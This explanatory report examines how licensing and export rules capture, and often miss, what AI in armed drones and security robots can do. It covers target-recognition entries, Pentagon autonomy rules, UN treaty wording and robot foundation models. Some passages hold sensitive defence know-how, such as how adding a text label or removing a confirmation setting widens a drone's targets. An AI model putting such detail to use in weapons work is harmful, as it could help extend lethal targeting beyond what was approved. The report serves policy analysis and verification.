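# Verifying what licensed AI can do in defence and security robots and drones

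## What is licensed, and what capability scope means

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the control of AI software. Examples include a drone that finds vehicles from the air and a legged robot that patrols a warehouse. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place these machines at the overlap of two older technologies, classical robotics and agentic AI (software that pursues a goal with some independence). Classical robots such as factory arms have bodies but can reason very little, while agentic AI mostly has no body. They admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device for an evolution of traditional robotics.

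Governments control the export, sale and military use of many defence and security robots and drones through licences, which are official permissions with conditions. An applicant states what the system is for, such as recognising military vehicles, and officials decide based on that statement and evidence about the machine. Existing rules sort machines mainly by function, performance, design purpose and user. A newer idea is to limit the capabilities of the AI inside. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from becoming the bodies of AI-enabled adversaries. It offers for consideration, among other policies, a ban on using artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, to control mobile robots. The robots would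 instead run on narrow AI, specialised for navigation and the job at hand. This proposal is not law, and it concerns hijacked robots more than weapons that a state builds for its own forces.

### How a camera image becomes an action

The example from here on is an invented drone, an armed quadcopter with a thermal camera. Its onboard computer has 16 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can fetch data from memory) of 100 GB/s. The computer runs a detector, a neural network with 25 million parameters that finds objects in pictures. The drone's export licence and the approval to field it are for the same task, recognising eight classes of military vehicle. A person confirms every strike.

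The drone's main sensor is a camera that measures infrared radiation, so a warm engine stands out against cool ground. Many times a second, it sends the computer a grid of brightness values. The detector is a neural network that multiplies and adds these values through a series of layers, using its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. It outputs rectangles around parts of the picture, each with a score for each of eight vehicle classes. Ordinary code then discards the rectangles whose highest score is below a threshold and matches the rest from frame to frame, so that a moving truck remains one object. Assigning a sensed object to a class in this way, without the object's cooperation, is called target recognition, though legal definitions vary.

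The radio link carries the picture and its rectangles to the operator. If the operator confirms a target, guidance code turns the rectangle's position into a steering command. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 32 degrees, each pixel spans about 0.05 degrees, so a vehicle 100 pixels left of centre is about 5 degrees to the left. The flight controller changes the speeds of the four motors, which are the drone's actuators, until the vehicle is in the middle of the picture. The loop repeats with every new frame.

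The detector is the only part of this chain that was trained, and programmers wrote the rest. Some newer robots merge the steps. In the vision-language-action models that Perlo and colleagues describe, a network takes in images and text and produces movements much as a chatbot produces its next word. These are robot foundation models, meaning large models trained on varied data. A new sentence of instruction may be enough to give such a robot a different task. The example drone has no way to receive such instructions, but it does have spare memory. The detector takes up 50 MB at two bytes per weight, about 0.3 percent of the 16 GB. Camera frames, intermediate results and the operating system take up more, but most of the memory is unused. This may be innocent, for example if the maker bought a standard computer module.

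The radio link also makes it harder to say what counts as part of the machine. A drone with a modest model on board could be controlled by a much larger one on the ground. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Anyone checking the example drone would therefore want to know what its link accepts. A link that accepts only an operator's yes or no does not add to the drone's abilities, but one that accepts steering commands from any authorised computer lets the drone act on whatever that computer can work out.

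### Export licences, fielding approvals and operating permissions

People use the word "licence" loosely for permissions that different offices grant for different reasons.

The government of the exporting country issues the export licence. In the United States, the State Department licenses military goods and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials decide whether a specific item may go to a specific buyer and country for a specific use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy to approve the department's position on international sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Those sales go through existing procedures for technology security and foreign disclosure, not the review that the directive sets up for American weapons.

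That review is the best-documented example of approval to field a weapon, which a military grants to itself. Officials check whether the system works in realistic conditions, whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and whether the system complies with the law of war. For an autonomous weapon, the directive requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

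The example drone would not need the senior review. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. They still need testing and a legal review. Without its warhead, the drone would fall outside the directive entirely, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. Both boundaries depend on weapons and intended use, not on what else the onboard computer could do.

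Fielding a system can involve further permissions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September from Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. It lists operating and connection authorities, access to radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews as separate hurdles. A system can clear one of these while waiting on another, so a statement that the military "approved" it means little unless it specifies which approval was given.

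The directive's 2023 wording is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS dates the order to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline for the update in early September.

Permission to sell or operate a security robot is the least uniform of the three. The maker must comply with product-safety law before selling it, and the operator may need consent from an aviation authority, a city or the owner of the site. These bodies want to know whether the robot is safe around the public and lawful to use in that place. In the European Union, both the AI Act and the rules on machinery apply to robots, and Perlo and colleagues call this overlap confusing. They also judge that policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover all the concerns about embodied AI,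 which already includes security robots that patrol public spaces.

### Capability scope

Capability scope is all the tasks a system can perform, declared or not, including those it could perform after small changes. It is easily confused with the declared task, reliability at that task, and the degree of autonomy.

The declared task is the function that the applicant names and the licence permits, but the machine may be able to do more. The example drone's detector produces eight scores, none of them for people, so as installed it cannot report a person. But in learning to tell tanks from trucks, the network has learned to detect edges, outlines and patches of heat, which are also useful for finding many other things. An engineer with enough labelled thermal images of people could retrain part of the network and load the new weights onto the same computer, and the drone could then find people.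 Finding people is therefore within the drone's capability scope, even though it is not in the licence.

The scope depends on what counts as a small change. If no change counts, it covers only what the installed software does today. If any new software counts, it covers everything the airframe, camera and computer could ever support, and almost no drone would be narrow. Vermeer and colleagues are close to this wider reading, since they are concerned about a single software update. A usable definition has to state whether it allows a changed setting, a new instruction, a replacement file of weights, or retraining with a given amount of data and effort. There is no standard allowance, so two honest inspectors who assume different ones can reach opposite verdicts on the same drone.

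The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that the autonomy algorithms in AI-equipped weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the reviewing officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These are sensible safety measures, but they are also a reason to take modification seriously, because a process designed for correcting a detector quickly may also make it quick to install a different one.

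Reliability is how well the system performs the declared task. Suppose the example drone labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in a field trial. That figure is important to a commander, but a verifier cannot use it to determine whether the drone can also follow a person. Reliability does not indicate scope, because a machine that can do many things may be poor at its licensed task, and an excellent vehicle detector may be useless for anything else. The Department of Defense requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing takes place within those uses. Its definition of failure covers the loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as designed, so an undeclared ability that works perfectly is not a failure. The directive also requires analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is closer to the question of scope, but the purpose of that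 analysis is to ensure that the weapon works as anticipated.

Autonomy concerns whether a person or the machine decides. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that meets this definition may do one kind of task or many. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects radar emitters and attacks them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy is fully autonomous but narrow, because it does almost nothing except hunt radars. A security robot would be general but fully supervised if it ran a robot foundation model and could open doors, search bags, read signs and follow a visitor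 on request, but had to wait for a guard to approve each movement.

Autonomy can also change while the machine stays the same. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having a supervisor who may step in. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, but in the field an operator reportedly makes the final decision on every engagement. The operator's role is set by system design and operating procedure, and a military can revise procedure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions as current practice, and also describes future systems in which AI would initiate them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop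 for critical operational decisions.

Human confirmation describes how operators use the example drone today, but capability scope includes whether the drone could strike without it. If the confirmation step is one line in a settings file, a very small change would allow unconfirmed strikes on eight classes of vehicle. The change would have to be much larger if the warhead's firing circuit physically needs a signal that only the operator's console can generate, although the drone looks the same to its operator in both cases.

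The verifier, who checks such a machine against its licence, must therefore work out whether it can do anything else that matters. An undeclared ability matters if officials would have decided differently, or set different conditions, had the applicant declared it. Many undeclared abilities don't matter, such as a vehicle detector also noticing tractors, which would not lead anyone to refuse an export licence. Recognising people would matter for the example drone, and so would striking without confirmation. For a robot that guards a shopping centre, identifying faces might matter.

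Vermeer and colleagues expect compliance with limits on robot capability to be hard to verify, because even legitimate makers could build machines that meet the strict wording of a ban while sidestepping its intent, and because the number of robots would strain any inspection regime. Limits are also logically harder to prove than abilities. One demonstration is enough to prove that the drone can find people, but to prove that it can do nothing else of importance, a verifier would have to rule out every task that matters, under every change the definition allows.

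## How licensing rules define target recognition

The example drone's licence permits one task, recognising eight classes of military vehicle. That task involves several steps, and further steps lead from recognising a vehicle to attacking it. American export officials control some of these steps through entries about sensors and others through entries about flight and weapons, so a verifier has to be able to tell the steps apart.

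### From detection to attack

Automatic target recognition usually has four steps. Detection means noticing that part of the picture stands out from the background, such as a warm patch on a cold road. Classification puts the object in a broad class, such as tank or truck. Identification names the specific model, such as a T-72. Tracking links the results from one frame to the next. The example drone's detector finds and classifies objects in a single pass, ordinary code does the tracking, and nothing on board identifies models. People use these words inconsistently. Engineers who design sights usually say "recognition" for what computer scientists call classification, and diplomats use "identify" more loosely than either group.

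Recognition ends there. Selection begins when a person or a program picks one of the tracked objects to attack, and engagement begins when the weapon starts to attack it. On the example drone, the operator selects the target and guidance code carries out the engagement.

Software can also do the selecting. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone that the Swedish AI company tested in the snow at Karlskoga. A small onboard computer runs a detector from the widely used YOLO family to look for three kinds of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software then uses each vehicle's apparent size to work out where it is. On the example drone's camera, where a pixel spans about 0.87 milliradians (thousandths of a radian), a vehicle 2.3 m high that fills eight pixels must be about 330 m away. This calculation depends on classifying the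 vehicle correctly. If the computer mistakes a car 1.5 m high for a tank 2.3 m high, it will place the car about 50 percent farther away than it is. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent from single frames, and of one to two metres after averaging many frames, with more weight given to higher-confidence detections.

Next, a formula scores every vehicle found so far, and the highest-scoring one becomes the target. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. Once it finds the vehicle again, the drone steers towards it, correcting course 30 to 50 times a second.

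Recognition ends with the position estimate, and selection begins with the scoring formula. Scaleout offers a separate scouting mission in which the drone stops at the position estimate, sends its findings to headquarters and flies home. The company built the modules to work separately so that customers can match the level of autonomy to the mission, the aircraft and the rules of engagement. A licence that covers the recognition modules may therefore cover most of the code in a drone that selects its own targets.

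### The entries on recognition

The State Department keeps the list of military items that need its licence for export. The table shows the entries closest to target recognition and autonomy as of 9 July 2026, taken from *The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Entry | Item | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| XI(a)(3)(xxi) | Radar with non-cooperative target recognition | It can recognise a specific platform type without the platform's cooperation |
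| XI(a)(3)(xxii) | Radar with automatic target recognition | It recognises targets by structural features ("tank versus car") at a resolution finer than 0.3 m |
| XI(a)(8) | Unattended ground sensors | They have all four of: automatic detection; automatic tracking, classification, recognition or identification; a network that forms or heals itself; and self-location for placing targets on a map |
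| XII(c)(6)(i) | Mobile infrared systems for reconnaissance, scouting or surveillance | They provide real-time target recognition beyond 3 km |
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral infrared imaging systems | They automatically classify or identify military or intelligence targets or characteristics |
| VIII(h)(8) | Threat-adaptive autonomous flight control | It changes the aircraft's control or path to reduce the risk from hostile threats, without input from an operator or pilot |
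| VIII(h)(12) | Flight control and vehicle management for swarming drones | The drones interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to changes around them or, if armed, coordinate targeting |

In the radar entries, cooperation means something like an aircraft's transponder answering a radio query. A note excludes radars that can meet the listed criteria only with such transponders. The entry on recognising a "type" defines the word as civil aviation rules do, where it can mean a particular make and basic model. Recognising a type in that sense is closer to identification, while telling a tank from a car is classification. The two radar entries therefore cover different steps of the pipeline, although both have "recognition" in their names.

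Under the ground-sensor entry, the range of objects a sensor recognises can matter little. The entry covers a sensor that only tells wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, provided it has the required networking and can locate itself, but not one that distinguishes hundreds of kinds of vehicle if its network cannot form or repair itself.

None of the five recognition entries clearly covers the example drone. It has no radar, it isn't a ground sensor, its camera works in a single infrared band, and it cannot recognise a tank at close to 3 km, as the next calculation shows. It still needs a State Department licence because Category VIII covers armed aircraft. Another entry, XII(c)(3), covers target-detection systems "specially designed" for items on the list, which depends on what an item was developed for and what properties it has as a result. The drone is controlled because of its warhead and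 design purpose, regardless of the eight vehicle classes.

### What the 3 km line measures

The infrared entry seems to limit recognition most directly, since it uses the word and gives a figure for it. A note defines the target as a standard NATO tank, 2.3 m by 2.3 m from the front and 2.3 m by 6.4 m from the side. At 3,000 m, the front spans an angle of 2.3 / 3,000 radians, or about 0.77 milliradians.

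The entry does not specify how much detail recognition takes. Engineers usually estimate this with the Johnson criteria, named after John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army. In the 1950s he had observers look at scale models of military targets through image intensifiers. He compared their success with the finest pattern of dark and light stripes they could make out under the same conditions. For an even chance of success, they needed about one pair of stripes across the target's smallest dimension to detect it, four to recognise its class and a little over six to identify it. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair, one for the dark stripe and one for the light, so the four pairs needed for recognition take at least eight pixels.

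Each pixel can then span at most 0.77 / 8, or about 0.096 milliradians. Eight pixels across 2.3 m of tank gives 0.29 m per pixel, nearly the same resolution as the 0.3 m in the radar entry.

The example drone's pixels are about nine times too coarse. At 3 km, a tank's front fills less than one pixel, and it fills eight only when the drone is within about 330 m. A longer lens could bring the drone over the threshold without changing the detector, its weights or its eight classes. Narrowing the view from 32 degrees to about 3.5 would reduce each pixel to the required 0.096 milliradians, assuming sharp optics and clear air.

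If an engineer keeps the old lens and retrains the detector to recognise 800 kinds of object, including people, the drone becomes far more capable in the sense that worries a verifier, but its range against a tank is still about 330 m. Better software can extend the range somewhat. The Johnson criteria describe people looking at pictures, and a neural network may need more or less detail than a person does. A classifier that needed five pixels instead of eight would reach about 530 m. Adding classes does not bring the drone closer to 3 km, because the entry measures how far the sensor reaches, not how many kinds of object the classifier recognises.

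The entry may not require a classifier. Its examples include LRAS, a long-range thermal sight for American army scouts, and the soldier looking through such a sight can do the recognising. The drafters were controlling how far away an army can tell a tank from a truck, which is sensible but different from controlling what a computer has learned to find.

### The entries on autonomy

The last two entries in the table cover flight control without a person. A drone that turns away from an enemy radar without a command from a person would fall under VIII(h)(8), and a group of armed drones that divide targets among themselves would fall under VIII(h)(12). The number of kinds of object the drones can recognise does not affect either classification. The recognition entries apply whether a person or a program acts on the result.

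The State Department controls the step from recognising a target to attacking it mostly through the equipment that aims and fires. The list includes fire control systems in XII(a)(1), aircraft fire control computers in VIII(h)(16), and gun attachments "for automatic targeting" in I(h)(4). An entry on undersea equipment, XI(a)(1)(vi), comes closer to addressing recognition and attack together, since it covers autonomous systems that enable cooperative sensing and engagement by underwater vehicles.

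A drone that chooses its own targets falls under neither of the flight-control entries if it works alone and doesn't dodge threats. No entry depends on how such a drone picks its target. Scaleout's system, which the company tested on one aircraft, would probably fall outside both entries if the American list applied to it. Scaleout names swarm coordination as the logical next step, with drones dividing search areas and handing targets to one another, and that would bring the design close to VIII(h)(12). An armed version would need a licence either way.

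### A control on training software

The Commerce Department came closest to defining a narrow AI function in law in January 2020. It added software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery (pictures and three-dimensional scans of the ground) to its own control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 0D521. The rule covered only software that let users mark objects such as vehicles or houses through a graphical interface, evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the marked examples, trained a deep convolutional neural network to detect the object, and used that network to find the object in new imagery. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

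The department defined the training method narrowly but did not specify which objects the tool had to be trained to find. A tool that did the same training from typed commands, without the graphical interface, did not meet the definition. Neither did one that trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which researchers now also use for images. But a user could train a controlled tool to find either houses or missile launchers. The rule therefore controlled the tools for making new recognisers, and did not limit what a finished recogniser could find. No Munitions List entry in the table covers such tools.

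This control may no longer be in force. The Commerce Department uses this series of numbers for temporary controls, which lapse after a year unless extended. The department extended this one in 2021 and again in 2022. To extend it beyond three years, a senior official has to find that an extension is necessary for national security or foreign policy reasons. Without such a finding, or a permanent entry elsewhere on the list, the control ended in January 2023, so an exporter should check the current list before treating it as law.

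### A detector that accepts any text label

Applying any of the entries discussed so far requires someone to state what a system recognises. That is harder with open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words. Developers train one network on images and another on text until a picture of a truck and the word "truck" produce similar lists of numbers. When a user types a new phrase, the text network turns it into such a list, and the detector marks the parts of the picture that match it most closely, without any retraining. YOLO-World, published in 2024, works this way and builds on YOLOv8, the generation of detector that Scaleout used.

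A maker can also run the text network in advance and leave it out of the finished product. Suppose the example drone carried a detector of this kind, with eight vehicle phrases already converted into lists of 512 numbers at two bytes each. The vocabulary would take up 8 KB. The drone would still produce eight scores for each object, so someone watching a demonstration might notice nothing unusual. To add "person", an engineer would load one more kilobyte, without the retraining that the original detector needs. The drone might be unreliable at finding people, since these detectors learn mostly from ordinary colour photographs and the drone uses a thermal camera. But finding people would still be within its capability scope under almost any definition of a small change.

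Swapping one detector for the other would not change which entries in the table cover the drone. A farm drone shows how uncertain the wording of the multispectral imaging entry can be. Farmers survey crops with multispectral cameras, some of which work partly in the infrared. Suppose such a drone carries an open-vocabulary detector and its maker has loaded only "cow" and "tractor". As delivered, it does not "provide" automated classification of military targets, but it may once someone types "tank". If officials judged the drone as delivered, they would miss an ability that takes seconds to switch on, but if they judged it by what it could be asked to find, they would have to treat a good deal of farm equipment as military. The entry doesn't use the phrase "specially designed", so the maker's peaceful purpose does not by itself decide whether the entry applies.

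### "Identify, select and engage" at the United Nations

For more than a decade, diplomats have worked on the boundary between recognising a target and attacking it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their text deals directly with target selection, which the Munitions List entries do not. It is not a licensing rule, but governments may well borrow from it.

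In 2025 the chair of the treaty's expert group proposed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. Whether to also include "identify" was among the most debated questions of the week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The draft of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target".

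Adding the verb "identify" to a definition can narrow it, because a weapon then has to do three things to qualify. For instance, a simple landmine goes off under whatever presses on it, and one could argue that it identifies nothing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair put "identify" back and added a subparagraph to address the concern about narrowing.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists suggestions the group's chair made on 31 August 2026 on paragraph 25 of the draft final report, when the group was still working on the details. The group's understanding of that paragraph, recorded in a UN transcript, again uses the three verbs together. The group took "specific group of targets" to mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined for themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If those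 people specify only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects in it to identify, select and engage, the system remains within the characterisation of an autonomous weapon.

If the example drone could strike without confirmation, it would fall under the UN characterisation even with a licence limited to eight vehicle classes, because it would still decide which vehicles to attack. The characterisation also refers to what a weapon "can" do. A drone might therefore qualify even while its operators confirm every strike, if changing one line in a settings file would remove the confirmation step, though the text is open to argument on this point.

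This wording is not yet binding on anyone. The treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

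### The Swedish strike

A Swedish test shows how much can depend on the word "specific". *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a drone had bombed a target it had chosen itself. The headline adds that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map". Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* gives more detail from the developer's video. The drone was a low-cost munition from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from Scaleout. Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over if needed. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

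The developer's descriptions give less detail about the human role. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes onboard logic choosing the target based on "mission requirements" and data about the surroundings. The company's longer article from February mentions criteria that can be configured for each mission, but no map or area drawn by a person. That article may describe a different flight. Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate test, and the February article's three vehicle types do not include an armoured engineering vehicle.

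Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon with these abilities is autonomous, even with a pilot on standby. Under the UN wording, the answer depends on how specifically planners had defined the target. If they only drew a boundary on a map, the drone would still have to decide what to attack within it, so on the group's understanding the weapon would fall inside the characterisation. The answer would be different if they had already picked out that particular vehicle and sent the drone to find it. Tom's Hardware reports both that the drone ranked its targets and that it flew under human-set parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. The published accounts do not establish whether those parameters named one vehicle, favoured a type or only set a search area.

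In the Swedish case, a verifier would learn more from the mission file, which contains the boundary, weights and list of permitted targets, than from the detector. The detector in the February article was the smallest version of YOLOv8 and ran on a board that hobbyists can buy, so the system did not need unusually capable AI to go from recognising vehicles to choosing among them.

### Whether the technique should matter

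Many people in this debate think rules should address what a weapon does, regardless of how it is programmed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) notes that hardly anyone objects when a robot uses machine learning to spot obstacles while planning its path. An anti-personnel mine's automatic function, however, is ethically troubling even though the mine needs no AI. The paper concludes that regulators should examine individual capabilities, such as navigation or facial recognition, instead of treating autonomous weapons as a single class.

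This is convincing for judging harm, because a person a drone mistakes for a combatant is no better off if the mistake came from a handwritten rule. Rules about technique also become outdated, as the 2020 control on convolutional networks did once researchers began training transformers for the same work.

Limits are hard to check from the declared function alone. Two drones that perform the same function today can differ greatly in what they could do after a small change, depending on the technique they use. An open-vocabulary detector can look for people once someone enters the word, but a detector with fixed categories first needs new training data. An official who looks only at the declared function will treat both drones alike and has no reason to test the more easily changed one harder. Robot foundation models raise the same problem for actions.

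Conn and colleagues propose a public database of autonomous capabilities and a more detailed, probably confidential one for each military system. Both kinds would record the programming techniques behind each capability, its intended uses and its known risks. The databases for military systems would also list components inside and outside the system, such as external networks and user prompts. Nobody is required to keep such a record. If the example drone had one, the entry for its detector could read "eight fixed classes" or "any text label, eight loaded". Officials could grant the same licence in both cases, but in the second they would know to ask who can change the labels.

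## What would count as general capability in a robot or drone

A detector that accepts any text label can find new kinds of object without retraining, but it can only find objects. A robot foundation model has similar flexibility in movement and can perform a new action when given a new instruction. To license only narrow AI in robots, governments would need to tell such a model from a specialised controller. Existing rules and proposals, written mostly with chatbots in mind, offer four possible measures: training computation, model size, the breadth of tasks the model performs, and the range of its inputs and outputs.

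### From an instruction to a movement

When someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot to "put the plate in the sink", the robot's camera supplies a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The model divides the picture into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers. It also splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of the same length. A transformer then combines all these lists, layer by layer, so that the numbers for the squares showing the plate depend on the word "plate". Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, which is why a robot can respond correctly to an object that never appeared in its robot training data.

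The model then has to produce a movement. RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides each direction of movement into 256 steps and treats each step like a word. If one command can move the gripper up to 10 cm to either side, each step is about 0.8 mm. The model picks a step for each direction, each rotation and the gripper, one after another.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses a method called flow matching. Its model begins with random numbers for about the next second of movement, 50 positions for every joint, and corrects them in around ten passes. Each pass works as follows:

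a(τ + 0.1) = a(τ) + 0.1 × v(a(τ), images, instruction)

Here, a is the planned movement, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished plan), and v is the correction the network computes. In training, engineers mix noise into recorded movements and adjust the weights until v points from the noise towards the recording. The robot carries out the plan, takes new pictures and starts again.

The company's π0.5 model also generates an intermediate instruction. When told to clean the kitchen, it first generates a short text such as "pick up the plate" and then computes a movement to carry it out. No step is specific to plates, and the same weights can produce the movements for putting away laundry. On a drone, the output could be just four numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, upward speed and rate of turn.

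### Tasks and places outside the training data

How general such a model is depends on how well it works beyond its training data. For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes and added data from other robots and the web. It then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the data. In one experiment, performance improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, and with 104 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. The robots were tested in new rooms with new objects, but on familiar jobs such as putting dishes in a sink.

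Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a test in which the model learned eight short tasks, each part of a longer job such as packing a lunch box, from at most 100 demonstrations per task. It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of the eight, including two on which it succeeded every time. A person needs between 15 minutes and an hour to give 100 demonstrations. Someone with access to the weights could therefore add a task to such a robot in an afternoon, and a licence that named one permitted task would no longer describe everything the robot could do.

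*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts both what the camera will show next and how the robot will move. On real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. It also adapted to a different robot after 30 minutes of data from that robot. These results are better evidence of breadth than of reliability, because a robot that doubles a low score may still fail often.

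There is less evidence about drones. In *CognitiveDrone*, Lykov, Serpiva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 8,000 simulated flights that involved recognising people, understanding symbols and reasoning. The model completed 59.6 percent of its test tasks in simulation, and 77.2 percent when a second model simplified the instructions. Real wind and poor camera images would probably lower both figures.

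The developers chose the tasks in all four cases, so an independent tester might well find lower rates. But an ability that works only six times in ten is still part of a drone's capability scope.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department used it to set an export control, ECCN 4E091, on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The control exempted models whose weights anyone could already download. In May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the wider rule containing the control and would not enforce it. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, dates the rescission to that month.

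The same figure appeared in a Chinese proposal on 16 October 2026. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Akin, an American law firm, lists the entries in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

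As of 20 November 2026, China had not adopted these changes. The public comment period ended on 15 November. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note published on 17 November by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies not to treat the proposed bans and licences as law. Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

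The compute threshold would currently cover very little. As of 20 October, ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model estimated to have reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that.

Robot models are much further below the line. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a robot model with 3 billion parameters, built on a language model that had trained on 3 trillion tokens, this gives:

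6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^22 operations

Training on robot data would usually add little to this. The total is about 1/1,850 of the American and Chinese threshold, yet a model of this size can do housework in homes it has never been in. High compute doesn't show that a model is general either, since a developer can use an enormous amount of it on a model that only forecasts the weather. Regulators chose 10^26 to single out the most powerful chatbots and similar models, not to separate flexible robots from specialised ones.

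### Model size

The second criterion in Announcement No. 48, 2 trillion parameters, suits Chinese developers better. Many of them build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for any one token, so the models can be very large without a matching amount of training compute. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and expects several more companies to pass that threshold with their next releases. It also points out that companies choose how many parameters a model has, so one could stay just under the threshold.

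For robots, a threshold this high has the same defect as the compute threshold. Physical Intelligence's models have a little over 3 billion parameters, about 600 times fewer than the Chinese figure, and at two bytes per parameter they would fit in the example drone's memory. A lower threshold would still miss some robot models. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. This test would probably cover the Physical Intelligence models, but not SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 450 million parameters that Hugging Face released in 2025.

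The line could be lower still, between the example drone's 25 million parameters and SmolVLA's 450 million. But many ordinary image classifiers fall in that range, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller networks. A size limit could help flag machines for closer examination, but a definition of generality based on size would need constant revision.

### Large models inside exported machines

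Even if China adopts its draft, the new entries for large models may not apply to a robot that carries one. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad counts as an export of technology, but offering it to foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface does not, and neither does lightweight deployment on a local device.

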